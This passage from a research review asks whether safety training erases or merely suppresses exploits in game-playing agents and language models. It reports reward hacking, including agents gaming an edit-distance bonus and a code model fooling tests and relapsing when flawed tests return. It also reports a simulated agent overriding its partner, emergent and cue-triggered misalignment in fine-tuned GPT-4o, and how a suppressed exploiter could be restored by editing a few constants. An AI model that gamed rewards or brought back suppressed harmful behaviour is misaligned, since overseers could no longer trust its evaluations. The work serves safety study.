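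Leagues with separate networks are still in use. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a racing agent against its own past versions and a pool of 20 fixed policies. *Strategy Masking* (2025) uses a league for the bluffing game Coup, and every main exploiter starts from random weights, so it doesn't even share a starting point with the agent it attacks.

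### One network for a whole population

Training hundreds of separate networks is expensive, and each one has to learn the basics of the game again. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022), in *NeuPL*, proposed putting the whole population into one network instead. (This is Siqi Liu, who also led two follow-up papers, and not the Liu of the constrained decision transformer.) Their method, Neural Population Learning, uses a policy Π(a | s, σ), where the condition σ is a list of probabilities that describes which opponents to expect. Training repeats four steps:

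1. Assign each member of the population its own σ.
2. For each distinct σ, have the network play as that member against opponents drawn from σ, which the same network also plays, and update the weights to improve the member's results.
3. Estimate how well every member does against every other.
4. Use these estimates to calculate new values of σ.

In one version, σ is the equilibrium among the earlier members, the mixture from which none of them would gain by switching. An example is rock-paper-scissors with a first member that always plays rock.

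| Member | σ: weights on members 1, 2 and 3 | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; its behaviour is fixed | Rock |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | Paper |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | Scissors |
| 4 | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | Any mixture, since every move averages zero |

Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium between the first two members is always to play paper, and member 3 therefore trains against paper alone. When Liu and colleagues ran this version, the first three members converged on the three pure strategies and the fourth shifted towards facing a mixture of them. The same weights can therefore play either paper or scissors, depending on σ. If σ tells the network to expect rock, it plays paper, the strategy that exploits rock.

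The method also works in running-with-scissors, a video-game version of rock-paper-scissors in which players see only a small area around them and collect rocks, papers or scissors before a confrontation. The fourth member learned to watch its opponent and collect whatever would beat it, and the fifth learned to deceive the fourth. One network holds both strategies, and anyone who has the network and the list of σ values can run either.

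Developers can't delete such an exploiter by discarding a file, as they could in AlphaStar. Most of the network is common to all members. An encoder processes what the agent sees, a memory tracks what has happened, and σ enters only at the last part, the policy head. If the head's first layer is a standard one, it computes

W·h + V·σ + b,

where h is the output of the memory, W and V are tables of weights, and b is a list of constants. Suppose a developer fixes σ at a safe value, σ₀. The term V·σ₀ is then constant, so the developer can add it to b and delete V, and the network no longer accepts a code. But replacing the new constants with V·σ₁ + b would restore the member with code σ₁ exactly. In the rock-paper-scissors network, whose layers have 32 units, that means changing 32 numbers. An attacker without V would have to find them by search or further training. Liu and colleagues did not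 try this, but it follows from the arithmetic, and it resembles the toy network of Samanta and colleagues, in which resetting one constant restored a suppressed feature.

### What sharing made easier to learn

Liu and colleagues also tested whether sharing helps an agent discover new exploits. They froze a running-with-scissors population late in training and trained new agents to beat mixtures of its first two, four or seven members. Some new agents started from random weights, while others started with the encoder and memory from an earlier point in the same population's training. Both kinds learned to beat the two-member mixture, though those with random weights took longer. Against the four- and seven-member mixtures, the agents with random weights never learned to win, even after prolonged training, but the agents with transferred parts did.

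Shared populations were also stronger as a whole. One network with eight strategies could exploit populations of eight separately trained networks, even when the separate networks had twice as much training. Starting each separate network from the previous one's weights instead of random weights did not close the gap.

In the transfer experiment, the new agents inherited the donor network's ability to perceive the game and remember what had happened. This can look like quick relearning of a retained exploit, but their policy heads started from random weights, and they faced opponents that the donor network had not yet met. A former exploiter could have the same head start without retaining any of the exploit, so the matched agent has to play as well as the former exploiter.

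### Whether old members survive further training

Strategies stored in one network may not last. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that changing one member of the population changes the others. In their example, one player announces left, middle or right, and the other earns a reward for avoiding that direction. If the first player always announces left, the second learns to choose middle or right. Training never determines how the second player would respond to "right", and later updates to the shared weights can change that response arbitrarily.

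The training program deliberately preserves the old members. It saves a copy of the network at the start of each round. While a new member learns, a KL penalty keeps each existing member's behaviour close to its behaviour in that copy. With this method, one network held up to 64 strategies for each player.

Other recent systems rely on practice. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) trained one network to follow 192 combinations of commands about economy, army and tactics. A separate selector picks commands to suit the opponent. The researchers reserved a share of training games for commands chosen without the selector, so that the network would keep practising those the selector neglected. Against the two strongest opponents it had not met in training, the system won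 97 and 34 per cent of games, compared with 55 and 1 per cent for a similar agent without commands.

Single-network populations have become common. *Generative Evolutionary Meta-Solver (GEMS)* (2025) describes an aggressive push towards them, to save storage and let strategies share skills. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use shared conditional networks to train several candidate strategies at once, then keep the one that leaves the population least exploitable. A population is least exploitable when its best mixture of strategies gives opponents the least to gain by switching to their best reply. Dropping a candidate from the population doesn't by itself erase it from the network that generated it. In *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), researchers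 create new populations by sampling new codes from a trained network. A list of the strategies used in training may therefore not cover everything the network can do.

These systems show that one network can hold many competitive strategies while training continues to practise or protect them. None of these experiments measured how much training it takes to recover one exploiter's strategy after dropping it from training and continuing to train the rest.

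### Opponents that select the exploit

A shared Simplex NeuPL network could still exploit opponents if a developer deployed it with σ fixed at a neutral value so that nobody could ask for a particular exploiter. In *Simplex Neural Population Learning*, Liu, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) train the network on random mixtures of opponents as well as on the population's usual ones. The neutral σ gives every known opponent the same probability, so the network has to work out from play which one it faces.

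The calculation again uses Bayes' rule. Suppose there are eight possible opponents, each with a probability of 1/8, and the first few moves are ten times as likely to come from one of them as from any other. That opponent's probability rises to 10/17, or 0.59. A second clue of the same strength raises it to 100/107, or 0.93. The opponent's policy provides the likelihood here because the opponent's actions produce much of the situation, whereas the game-playing policy in the earlier discussion of mixtures provided no likelihood for the situations it met.

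Liu and colleagues tested this in goofspiel, a bidding game with hidden cards. They trained a small separate network to identify the opponent from the agent's memory, without letting it influence the agent. Its estimates closely matched the exact Bayesian answer. In running-with-scissors, the agent with the neutral setting scored much better against random mixtures of opponents than the equilibrium strategy did. The equilibrium strategy picks one member of the population at the start of a game and uses it throughout.

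Against opponents from a separately trained population, the agent tended at first to guess that it was facing the members of its own population that played most like them. A person who happens to play like a familiar weak opponent might therefore elicit the strategy that exploits that opponent.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) applies a similar idea to poker without a code for the opponent. After training against a league, deliberately flawed players and its own past versions, its agent reads the history of a session to learn how to exploit the other player's habits. An agent like this is meant to exploit opponents, and it would keep that skill if the exploiters were removed from the league after training.

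### Codes that don't produce their strategy

Restricting or testing the codes (z) is useful only if the agent follows them. Huang and colleagues, who built ROA-Star, found that a main agent given a particular z did not always carry out the corresponding strategy, so they recorded how far its actual build order departed from the requested one.

Part of the problem was the bonus for following z. AlphaStar based it on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into another, which counts every missing item as one error regardless of importance. Huang and colleagues report that agents easily hacked the bonus by building the common military units on the list and skipping the critical ones.

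For codes that the main agent followed poorly, the researchers gave exploiters a stricter reward that counted correct items only up to the first mistake. They also trained the agents directly to choose the item that should have come next. On six unusual build orders, they measured how often an agent that got every earlier item right also completed the last one. The rate was zero for all six with AlphaStar's bonus and ranged from 50 to 80 per cent with the new method.

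Leenders and colleagues found a less obvious version of this problem. By the end of training, their network met the success criterion for the command "harass" 79 per cent of the time. But in matched games, the share of workers in the enemy's half was 8.8 per cent with the command and 10.9 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By contrast, a command to build heavy units raised their share of the new army from zero to 100 per cent.

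Checking a request before safety training, as with the reckless lap, therefore matters even when a command has a high recorded success rate.

### Exploiters that restart from the main agent

ROA-Star also changes where exploiters come from. Huang and colleagues saw exploiters in their copy of AlphaStar gradually lose the ability to beat the main agent, probably because it had become too strong for opponents that restarted from imitation. Their league therefore restarts exploiters in three ways. Half of the restarts use the imitating network with codes that the main agent follows badly, and 20 per cent use it with no code. The other 30 per cent use the main agent's latest weights with a code from the 10 per cent with which the main agent wins most often. Each of these exploiters keeps its code until the next restart, so it can concentrate on one strategy.

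Starting an exploiter from the main agent's weights makes sense only if those weights already contain much of what the exploiter needs. Huang and colleagues say that such an exploiter inherits the main agent's strongest strategies and looks for weaknesses in the fine control of units. If a league can turn its main agent into an exploiter by fixing a code and training a little further, someone who obtained a deployed main agent might be able to do the same.

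The experiments don't show how much further training this takes. The main agent became stronger in leagues with these exploiters than in leagues without them, but adding them changed the starting weights, the choice of codes and the proportions of the different exploiters all at once. The researchers also didn't measure how much sooner an exploiter succeeds when it starts from the main agent's weights instead of the imitating network's. Even if it succeeded much sooner, that might reflect general skill, as in the NeuPL transfer experiment.

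The exploiters start from strategies that the main agent still uses successfully, so they aren't evidence that it has kept an exploit it no longer uses. The method also doesn't copy an exploiter's discoveries into the main agent's weights. A test of retention would need a main agent that had dropped an exploit and a matched agent to compare it with.

### When exploitation would be unsafe

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the point of playing is to find the opponent's weakness. A cannon rush is legal in StarCraft II, and nobody needs to remove it from AlphaStar. On this view, an exploiter is "unsafe" only by analogy with settings where such behaviour would harm someone.

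The objection is right about StarCraft. League training rewards any strategy that wins, so a main agent normally drops an exploit because it has stopped working. Safety training is meant to stop behaviour that may still score well under the original reward. An exploit that still scores well might be easier to bring back, because further training with the old reward would immediately favour it. The leagues provide no evidence on this, since none of them trained an agent to refrain from a winning strategy.

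The word would apply literally if the same methods produced agents for settings where the other side's losses matter. For example, a company might train a purchasing agent against a population of bluffers and then have it negotiate with small suppliers. If the agent had learned to infer an opponent's type, as Simplex NeuPL does, it could recognise a supplier who was short of cash and hold out for a ruinously low price. The deception that won at running-with-scissors would be fraud here if the agent made false claims about a rival offer.

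A strategy for handling uncooperative partners could cause a different problem in teams of people and machines. In a 2024 experiment by Liu and colleagues, two players controlled the front and rear legs of a simulated cheetah and earned the same reward for running forward. The researchers report that the rear player learned to test its partner and took control of the whole body if the partner seemed uncooperative. This was useful in the simulation, but an agent that steers a vehicle with a person might mistake the person's caution for incompetence and override them.

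Reaching an equilibrium also doesn't make such an agent fair. The 2024 method leads towards an equilibrium, where no player would gain by changing strategy alone, but it doesn't control which equilibrium that is. Some players can be much worse off in one than in another. In two games where the players' interests partly overlapped, the method missed the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

Developers in these settings could still find weaknesses by using exploiters kept in separate networks. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) does this for games that are not purely competitive. Each round trains a fresh exploiter that has only 1,605 parameters and is easy to discard, and exploiters make up 30 per cent of the main system's later training opponents. However, an exploiter trained from scratch may fail to find a strong agent's weaknesses, as the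 random-weight agents did in the NeuPL experiments.

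## Does later training erase an unwanted behaviour or only stop its use?

Safety training adjusts an agent's weights using the episodes it practises. An agent that practises only good laps is not directly corrected for what it would do if asked for a reckless one. Whether the reckless behaviour survives depends on how much the adjustments from good laps also change the agent's response to that request.

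### How an update under one condition affects another

Suppose a developer trains the agent under a safe condition, z, and wants to know what happens under another condition, z′. Training moves the weights by a small step η·g, where g is the direction of the update and η its size. To first order, the log-probability of an action a under z′ then changes by

Δ log π(a | s, z′) ≈ η · ⟨g, ∇ log π(a | s, z′)⟩.

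The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s, z′), lists how strongly each weight affects the log-probability of action a under z′. The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which multiplies the update and the gradient weight by weight and adds up the results. If the update changes only weights that don't affect the action under z′, the product is zero and the behaviour survives there. If the product is negative, the action becomes less likely under z′ too. If it is positive, training under the safe condition makes the unsafe action more likely under z′.

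This approximation holds for one small step. Over thousands of steps, small products can add up, and the gradients change as the weights move.

A simple example shows how a behaviour can partly survive later training. Networks usually give each action a score, called a logit, and convert the scores into probabilities. Lowering an action's logit by x, with the other scores fixed, divides its odds by e^x. Suppose the unsafe action's logit is the sum of a term shared by all conditions and a term for the current condition, and that training under the safe condition lowers the shared term and the safe condition's term by 2 each. The action's odds then fall by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, under the safe condition, but only by a factor of e², or about 7, under the reckless condition, because only the shared term has changed there.

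| Condition | Unsafe action before training | Change in logit | Unsafe action after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10% | −4 | 0.2% |
| Reckless | 95% | −2 | 72% |

Gradients under different conditions overlap only in the shared term, so their inner product is half that of gradients under the same condition, which overlap in both terms. The logit therefore falls half as far when the conditions differ.

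Training for longer may not erase the behaviour completely. When an agent chooses between one safe and one unsafe action, the average policy-gradient update to the logit is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the unsafe action. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.002 when p is 0.002. Once the unsafe action is rare under the safe condition, more training there barely lowers its probability, even if it is still common under the reckless condition.

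Real networks don't divide neatly into shared and separate terms, so we have to find out by experiment how much is shared. Two well-known sets of experiments seem to give opposite answers.

### Fine-tuning that covers up an old skill

Jain and colleagues based their wrapper result partly on small transformers that count letters. They pretrained a network to count how often a named letter appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always appeared exactly once more than a, so the network could get the right answer by counting a, which it had learned to do in pretraining, and adding one.

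Networks that had rarely counted b in pretraining tended to learn this shortcut. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, which keeps weight updates small, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a and damaged the new ability to count b. A linear probe, a simple detector trained on a network's activations, could still detect the number of a's.

Jain and colleagues then retrained the networks to count a. Networks that had often practised counting b in pretraining recovered the old skill within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely practised it took about 3,000. A control network that had learned to count b but never a needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only with the larger of two learning rates. The old skill had therefore survived in both groups, but it saved much less training in the networks that had rarely practised counting b.

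A second experiment used small language models that write children's stories. The models had learned to include a plot twist on request, and the researchers fine-tuned them in three ways to stop. Two of the methods left twists in 31 to 69 per cent of stories, so they had hardly suppressed the behaviour in the first place. The third cut the share to 12 per cent, which was also the rate for a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. This makes it the fairest comparison:

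| Retraining steps | Twists after suppression, larger learning rate | Twists in the control model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The suppressed model had a clear head start, but the figures are noisy. Nearly all the percentages Jain and colleagues report are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each may be based on as few as 16 stories.

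*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) cites other work in which fine-tuning modified a network's existing mechanisms more often than it replaced them. In the counting task, the old skill was useful for the new one, so training put little pressure on the network to lose it. An exploit and a safe mode could be related in the same way, since the racing agent needs much the same control of the car to circle a checkpoint as to complete a lap. But Jain and colleagues found that a larger learning rate could damage the old skill more, so gentle fine-tuning commonly produces a wrapper over the old skill but doesn't always do so.

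### Reinforcement learning that loses an old skill

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied agents that could already handle the later part of a task. They divided the task's states into close ones, which the agent meets from the start, and far ones, which it reaches only after learning to get past the close ones. While the agents trained on the close states, they quickly lost their skills in the far ones.

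One of the tasks was Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player crosses a series of rooms full of traps. The researchers pretrained an agent on the game from Room 7 onwards and then made it play from the beginning. As it learned the opening rooms, its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably. After about 20 million steps it began to reach Room 7 again and improved there, but it never regained its original success rate.

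In another task, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall in one episode. The pretrained agent could do the last two stages. After 100,000 steps of further training, its success rate at the final stage had fallen to zero, although it still gave high probabilities to some of the correct actions in recordings of the original agent. By 500,000 steps, those probabilities had fallen sharply throughout the recordings. They did not return to their old values when the agent relearned the stage, which suggests that it had found a new solution instead of recovering the old one.

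On the full robot task, this agent did no better than one that started from random weights. That looks like removal in the sense defined earlier. The comparison doesn't isolate how much training relearning takes, because both agents had to master the first two stages before they could practise the last two. But the results for each stage also show slow recovery on the last two once the agent reached them.

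The third task was NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels each time. The agent had learned by imitating 115 billion steps of play from AutoAscend, a hand-written program. It scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse, and it did not recover. One skill it lost was solving a box-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon, which earns no immediate points but unlocks valuable equipment.

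If this pattern holds for exploits, safety training might erase some of them without targeting them. A racing agent that has stopped circling no longer faces backwards near a checkpoint, so updates that improve its normal driving could overwrite what it used to do there. But the agents in these experiments had a lot to learn in the close states. A racing agent that already drives good laps would need much smaller updates, so its old behaviour might change much less.

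### Replay, penalties and frozen parts

An agent's behaviour determines which situations it trains on, whereas a developer fine-tuning a network on a fixed dataset chooses them in advance. Wołczyk and colleagues found that protecting the old policy prevented much of the forgetting if they protected it in the right situations.

| Method | What it protects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kickstarting | The old policy's action probabilities in states that the agent now visits | Best on NetHack, with over 10,000 points; failed on the other two tasks |
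| Behavioural-cloning replay | The old policy's action probabilities in stored states from its earlier training | Preserved success in Room 7; completed all four robot stages 80% of the time |
| Elastic weight consolidation | The weights that mattered most to the old policy | Better than no protection, but worse than the best alternative on each task |

Kickstarting and replay both use a KL penalty to keep the new policy close to the old one. In NetHack, kickstarting did not fully preserve the agent's puzzle-solving skill, because the agent rarely reached the puzzle early in training. Replay preserved the skill by training the agent on stored examples of the puzzle. AlphaStar's imitation penalty is closer to kickstarting.

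Developers use replay and penalties to stop an agent from losing useful skills, but these methods could also preserve an exploit. If the stored states include exploit episodes, replay teaches the agent to repeat the exploit. A penalty that covers only safe episodes would protect the exploit less directly, through any weights that the safe behaviour and the exploit share.

*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that lose access to their original data after pretraining. In one design, a network proposes several plausible actions and a second network, the critic, picks the one it scores highest. When the researchers kept training the first network on the agent's own recent behaviour, its range of actions narrowed and performance collapsed. When they froze it and trained only the critic, the agent kept improving. On a task with two cubes, the agent's final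 success rate was 85 per cent with immediate freezing and 40 per cent without freezing.

Freezing the proposing network worked only when it could represent several distinct kinds of action in the same situation. Islam and colleagues did not study unsafe actions, but if the original data included them, the frozen network in their design would go on proposing them, and the agent would avoid them only because the critic gave them low values. Replacing the critic could make the agent choose them again.

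### Whether broad pretraining protects old skills

Large pretrained networks may retain more than small ones. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tests this with robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input. The policies learned ten tasks in sequence by imitating demonstrations, without reinforcement learning.

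Even the pretrained models forgot a lot when later training included no data from old tasks. On one group of tasks, the success rate of Pi0, one of the pretrained models, fell by an average of 70 percentage points after it was trained on later tasks. When the researchers reused a fifth of each old task's data in later training, the average drop was close to zero.

The researchers also measured how long it takes to relearn a task after severe forgetting. They took the part of Pi0 that processes images and language, as it was after learning the next task, and retrained the model on the old task. The model regained its best success rate in 6 to 11 per cent of the original training time. A small policy without pretraining needed 136 to 187 per cent on three of the four groups of tasks and 33 per cent on the other.

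Pi0 had kept most of what it needed for the tasks, even though success rates alone suggested that both kinds of model had forgotten them. This is the clearest evidence that pretraining could explain why the wrapper result differs from the losses in reinforcement learning. But Pi0 and the small policy also differ in size and design, so other explanations remain possible. Pi0 also forgot little when the researchers trained it from random weights and gave it plenty of old data to practise on, though it learned the tasks less well to begin with. The comparison also lacks a model that learned the later task but never the old one. Such a model might have picked up the old task quickly too.

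Many game-playing agents have no broad pretraining, so they may behave more like the small policy. AlphaStar, which began by imitating people, falls somewhere in between.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

Supervised fine-tuning trains a network to imitate a fixed set of examples, while on-policy reinforcement learning trains it on attempts made with its current policy. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared these methods on three language-model tasks and one robot task, which was to pick up a can. When the two methods reached similar success on the new task, reinforcement learning had left earlier skills nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had damaged them.

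Their explanation is that on-policy training tends to find the successful policy nearest to the old one. Suppose that at one bend the racing agent takes the inside line with probability 0.6, takes the outside line with probability 0.1, and turns back to circle the checkpoint with probability 0.3. If the reward treats both lines as equally good, reinforcement learning can remove the circling and keep the ratio between the other two, giving probabilities of 0.86 for the inside line and 0.14 for the outside. Imitating a driver who always takes the outside line gives 0 and 1. Both methods stop the circling, but the KL divergence from the old policy is log(1/0.7) = 0.36 for reinforcement learning and log(1/0.1) = 2.3 for imitation.

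Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the successful policy with the smallest divergence from the starting one. The proof assumes a finite set of outputs and a simple family of policies. They also tested the link between divergence and forgetting in a small image classifier. They first trained it to recognise digits and clothes, then only to tell even digits from odd ones. Its divergence from the earlier network on the digit task explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much it forgot about clothes. For language models, the figure was 71 per cent.

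The theorem and the best predictor measure divergence in opposite directions, though both directions worked well in the classifier. Supervised fine-tuning on the set of correct labels closest to the original network's behaviour caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. How far the policy moves therefore seems to matter more than the choice of method. How much the weights changed was a much poorer predictor of forgetting, explaining 34 to 58 per cent of the variation. A developer therefore can't conclude from a large change in the weights during safety training that an exploit has gone.

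In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their tests, so they attribute the advantage to on-policy data. Models also forgot much less during supervised fine-tuning if they generated new training examples at the start of each pass through the data.

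They then simulated the process with simple bell curves. When the starting policy had a single peak, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than supervised fine-tuning, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old behaviour compared with 0.64. When the policy had separate peaks for the old and new behaviours, supervised fine-tuning lost 0.12 and reinforcement learning left the old peak largely intact. A conditioned agent with distinct modes looks more like the second case, though nobody has shown that the simulation applies to such agents.

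Supervised examples can also teach a network things unrelated to success. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier trained only on correct answers, some of which appear more often than other, equally correct ones. Learning to favour the more common answers can shift the classifier's boundary between right and wrong answers on older tasks. Reinforcement learning that rewards every correct answer equally avoids this source of interference, at least when gradients are exact and the classifier starts with no preference among correct answers. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports that reinforcement learning caused negligible loss of instruction-following in one family of language models.

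On-policy data can't be the whole explanation, because the agents that forgot their skills in NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge trained with versions of PPO, an on-policy method. They may have forgotten more because their policies had to change more. Before fine-tuning, a language model often gives a fair probability to the right answer, while the Montezuma agent had never seen the opening rooms.

Safety training often teaches an agent to choose among behaviours it already has, which may require only a small change to the agent. If so, the methods that best preserve an agent's useful skills may also be the most likely to preserve its exploits under conditions that training doesn't cover. This is a conjecture, because these studies measured unrelated skills, not a behaviour that training was meant to suppress. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know why larger changes disrupt old knowledge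 or whether the pattern holds for the largest models. They did not test online methods that learn from stored experience, which are common in reinforcement learning.

### What happens when a flawed reward returns

A more direct test is to let an agent learn an exploit from a flawed reward, train it on a corrected reward until the exploit becomes rare, and then restore the flaw. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) did this in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* with a 14-billion-parameter language model that writes computer programs. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed, but the model could fool the tests in three ways, one of which was to return an object that counts as equal to anything. Under this reward, hacks settled above 25 per cent of the model's answers after 164 steps.

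At about step 180, when 40 per cent of answers were hacks, the researchers switched to a complete set of tests. The share fell to 6 per cent within 20 steps and later to 3 per cent. After 80 steps they switched back to the flawed tests, and hacking returned to 25 per cent in only 22 steps.

During the correction, the researchers also asked the model to assess a fixed set of hacks. They counted how often it could tell that a hack failed the task, predict that the flawed tests would accept it, and explain why. It did all three for about 73 per cent of the hacks throughout, so it could still describe how the exploits worked after it had almost stopped using them.

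Hacking returned more than seven times as fast as it first appeared, but not all of that difference is evidence of a retained mode. The retrained model had 260 steps of programming practice that the original model lacked. A better comparison would use a model that had trained for 260 steps on the complete tests and was then trained on the flawed ones for the first time. The retrained model also had a head start because it still hacked 3 per cent of the time, and reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. Going from 3 to 25 per cent multiplies the odds of a hack by 11, compared with more than 3,000 when starting from one in 10,000.

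When Beigi and colleagues blocked two of the three exploits, the model shifted to the remaining one, using it in 49 to 61 per cent of answers within 60 steps. Training with random rewards brought the model's ability to explain the hacks back towards its original level of about 15 per cent, so that ability was not permanent. But the model cannot learn how to do the task properly from random rewards.

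Hacking can return even when nobody changes the reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes language models that went back to hacking after a period of solving problems legitimately. The fewer correct solutions the researchers allowed to count towards each update, the sooner the hacking returned. With easier problems, one of two models kept solving them legitimately, but the other still relapsed. A suppressed exploit may therefore be more likely to return if later training makes legitimate solutions hard to find.

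No published study appears to have run an equivalent of the corrected-reward test on agents that learn games or robot control by reinforcement learning, comparing how fast the old agent and a fresh one learn the exploit. Two studies cover parts of this test. *MONA* (2025) retrained an agent that always exploited its reward in a simple simulated environment, using a method meant to remove the incentive. The agent learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as one that started from scratch. This measures how quickly an agent gives up an exploit, but is only weak evidence of how quickly it could take it up again.

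*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repairs flawed rewards in simulations of traffic control, blood-glucose monitoring and a pandemic. New agents trained on the repaired rewards performed nearly optimally, although the glucose agent got worse when training ran for much longer than the repair process had. Because these agents were new, the tests don't show what an agent trained on the flawed rewards would retain after retraining on the repaired ones, but the same simulations could be used to find out.

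### When slow relearning is misleading

An old agent might retain part of an exploit even if it took as long to relearn the exploit as a fresh agent took to learn it. Networks can lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things, after long training on changing tasks. This loss would slow relearning while the retained part of the exploit sped it up, and the two effects could cancel out.

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a repeating sequence of Atari games, spending 20 million frames on each. The agents usually did well on their first visit to a game. On later visits they learned more slowly and reached lower scores, and some eventually stopped improving. They did worse than a fresh agent would have. Fewer of the network's units were active on each return, which weakened the gradients available for training.

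Agents trained on ten variants of the game Breakout also got worse over successive visits, but agents trained on variants of Freeway recovered faster each time and beat their earlier scores. Similar tasks can therefore help or hinder relearning, and the researchers found it hard to predict which would happen.

Those agents learned partly from stored experience. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) report that on-policy agents also commonly lose plasticity when their environment changes. Several remedies from other settings failed, and some were worse than no remedy.

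Matching the agents on skill isn't enough, because lost plasticity can make a retained exploit look erased. The matched agent should also have trained for as long as the old one and on equally varied tasks.

### Forgetting can erase safe behaviour too

Later training also affects behaviours that developers want to keep. In *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, Wang, White and White (2025) took agents that had learned to control simulated robots from recorded data and let them continue learning by trial and error. With one common algorithm, agents in two of three tasks fell to near-random performance before they recovered. The better agents tended to lose the most. More cautious algorithms largely prevented the drop but learned more slowly.

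Wang and colleagues give the example of a hospital heating and cooling system that may eventually learn to use less energy, but patients can't wait through a period when it has forgotten how to keep the rooms at a safe temperature. Some of these failures may not involve forgetting. The agent may overestimate the value of an action that its data never covered, try it, and abandon a good routine until it learns that the estimate was wrong.

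A safety habit can also disappear without any drop in average performance. Suppose a developer teaches the racing agent to slow down near spectators, then fine-tunes it for wet tracks in a simulator with no spectators. The agent no longer practises slowing down, and the wet-track updates may change the weights that the habit depends on, so it could become less cautious while its lap times improve. Jain and colleagues warn that developers can accidentally remove a safety wrapper in this way, and harmless fine-tuning can also have unexpected effects on misaligned language models.

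Developers can protect safe behaviour by having the agent practise stored examples of it. But storing everything the old agent did will protect its exploits too, so a developer has to know which episodes are safe and store only those. Wołczyk and colleagues leave it to future research to separate the behaviours an agent should keep from those it should forget.

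## What have language models shown about inputs that bring back suppressed behaviour?

Developers usually check a retrained language model by asking it ordinary questions. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some models passed these checks and then misbehaved when a prompt resembled the data they had learned the misbehaviour from. The researchers had caused the misbehaviour on purpose, so they knew which cues to try.

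### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour on many subjects that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow subject. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws and not mention them. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

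Many later studies use their test, which consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 for alignment. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to these eight questions 20 per cent of the time, but only 6 per cent of the time on a wider set of 48. The eight questions therefore make the problem look more common than it is.

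The rate also rose from 20 to 65 per cent when the prompts suggested a coding task. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for misalignment that appears only when the input contains certain cues. They tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the training data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three gave good results on the standard questions but left some conditional misalignment.

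### Mixing in harmless examples

In one experiment, every fish recipe in the training data contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. After training on a mixture with 20 per cent fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 per cent when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. Neither question asked for a recipe, so fish had become a cue for harmful behaviour in general. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers even to ordinary questions.

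The researchers then mixed Betley's insecure code with helpful answers to everyday requests. They tested the models with and without a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message. The prompt contained only an instruction to write the answer inside a Python code template.

| Share of insecure code | Model | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with the coding prompt |
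|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Making just 10 per cent of the training data harmless was enough to nearly eliminate GPT-4o's misaligned answers to the standard questions. Under the coding prompt, however, the rate of misaligned answers barely fell even when 80 per cent of the data was harmless and 20 per cent was insecure code. With that mix, the prompt multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by at least 70. Some misalignment remained under the prompt even when insecure code made up only 5 per cent of the data.

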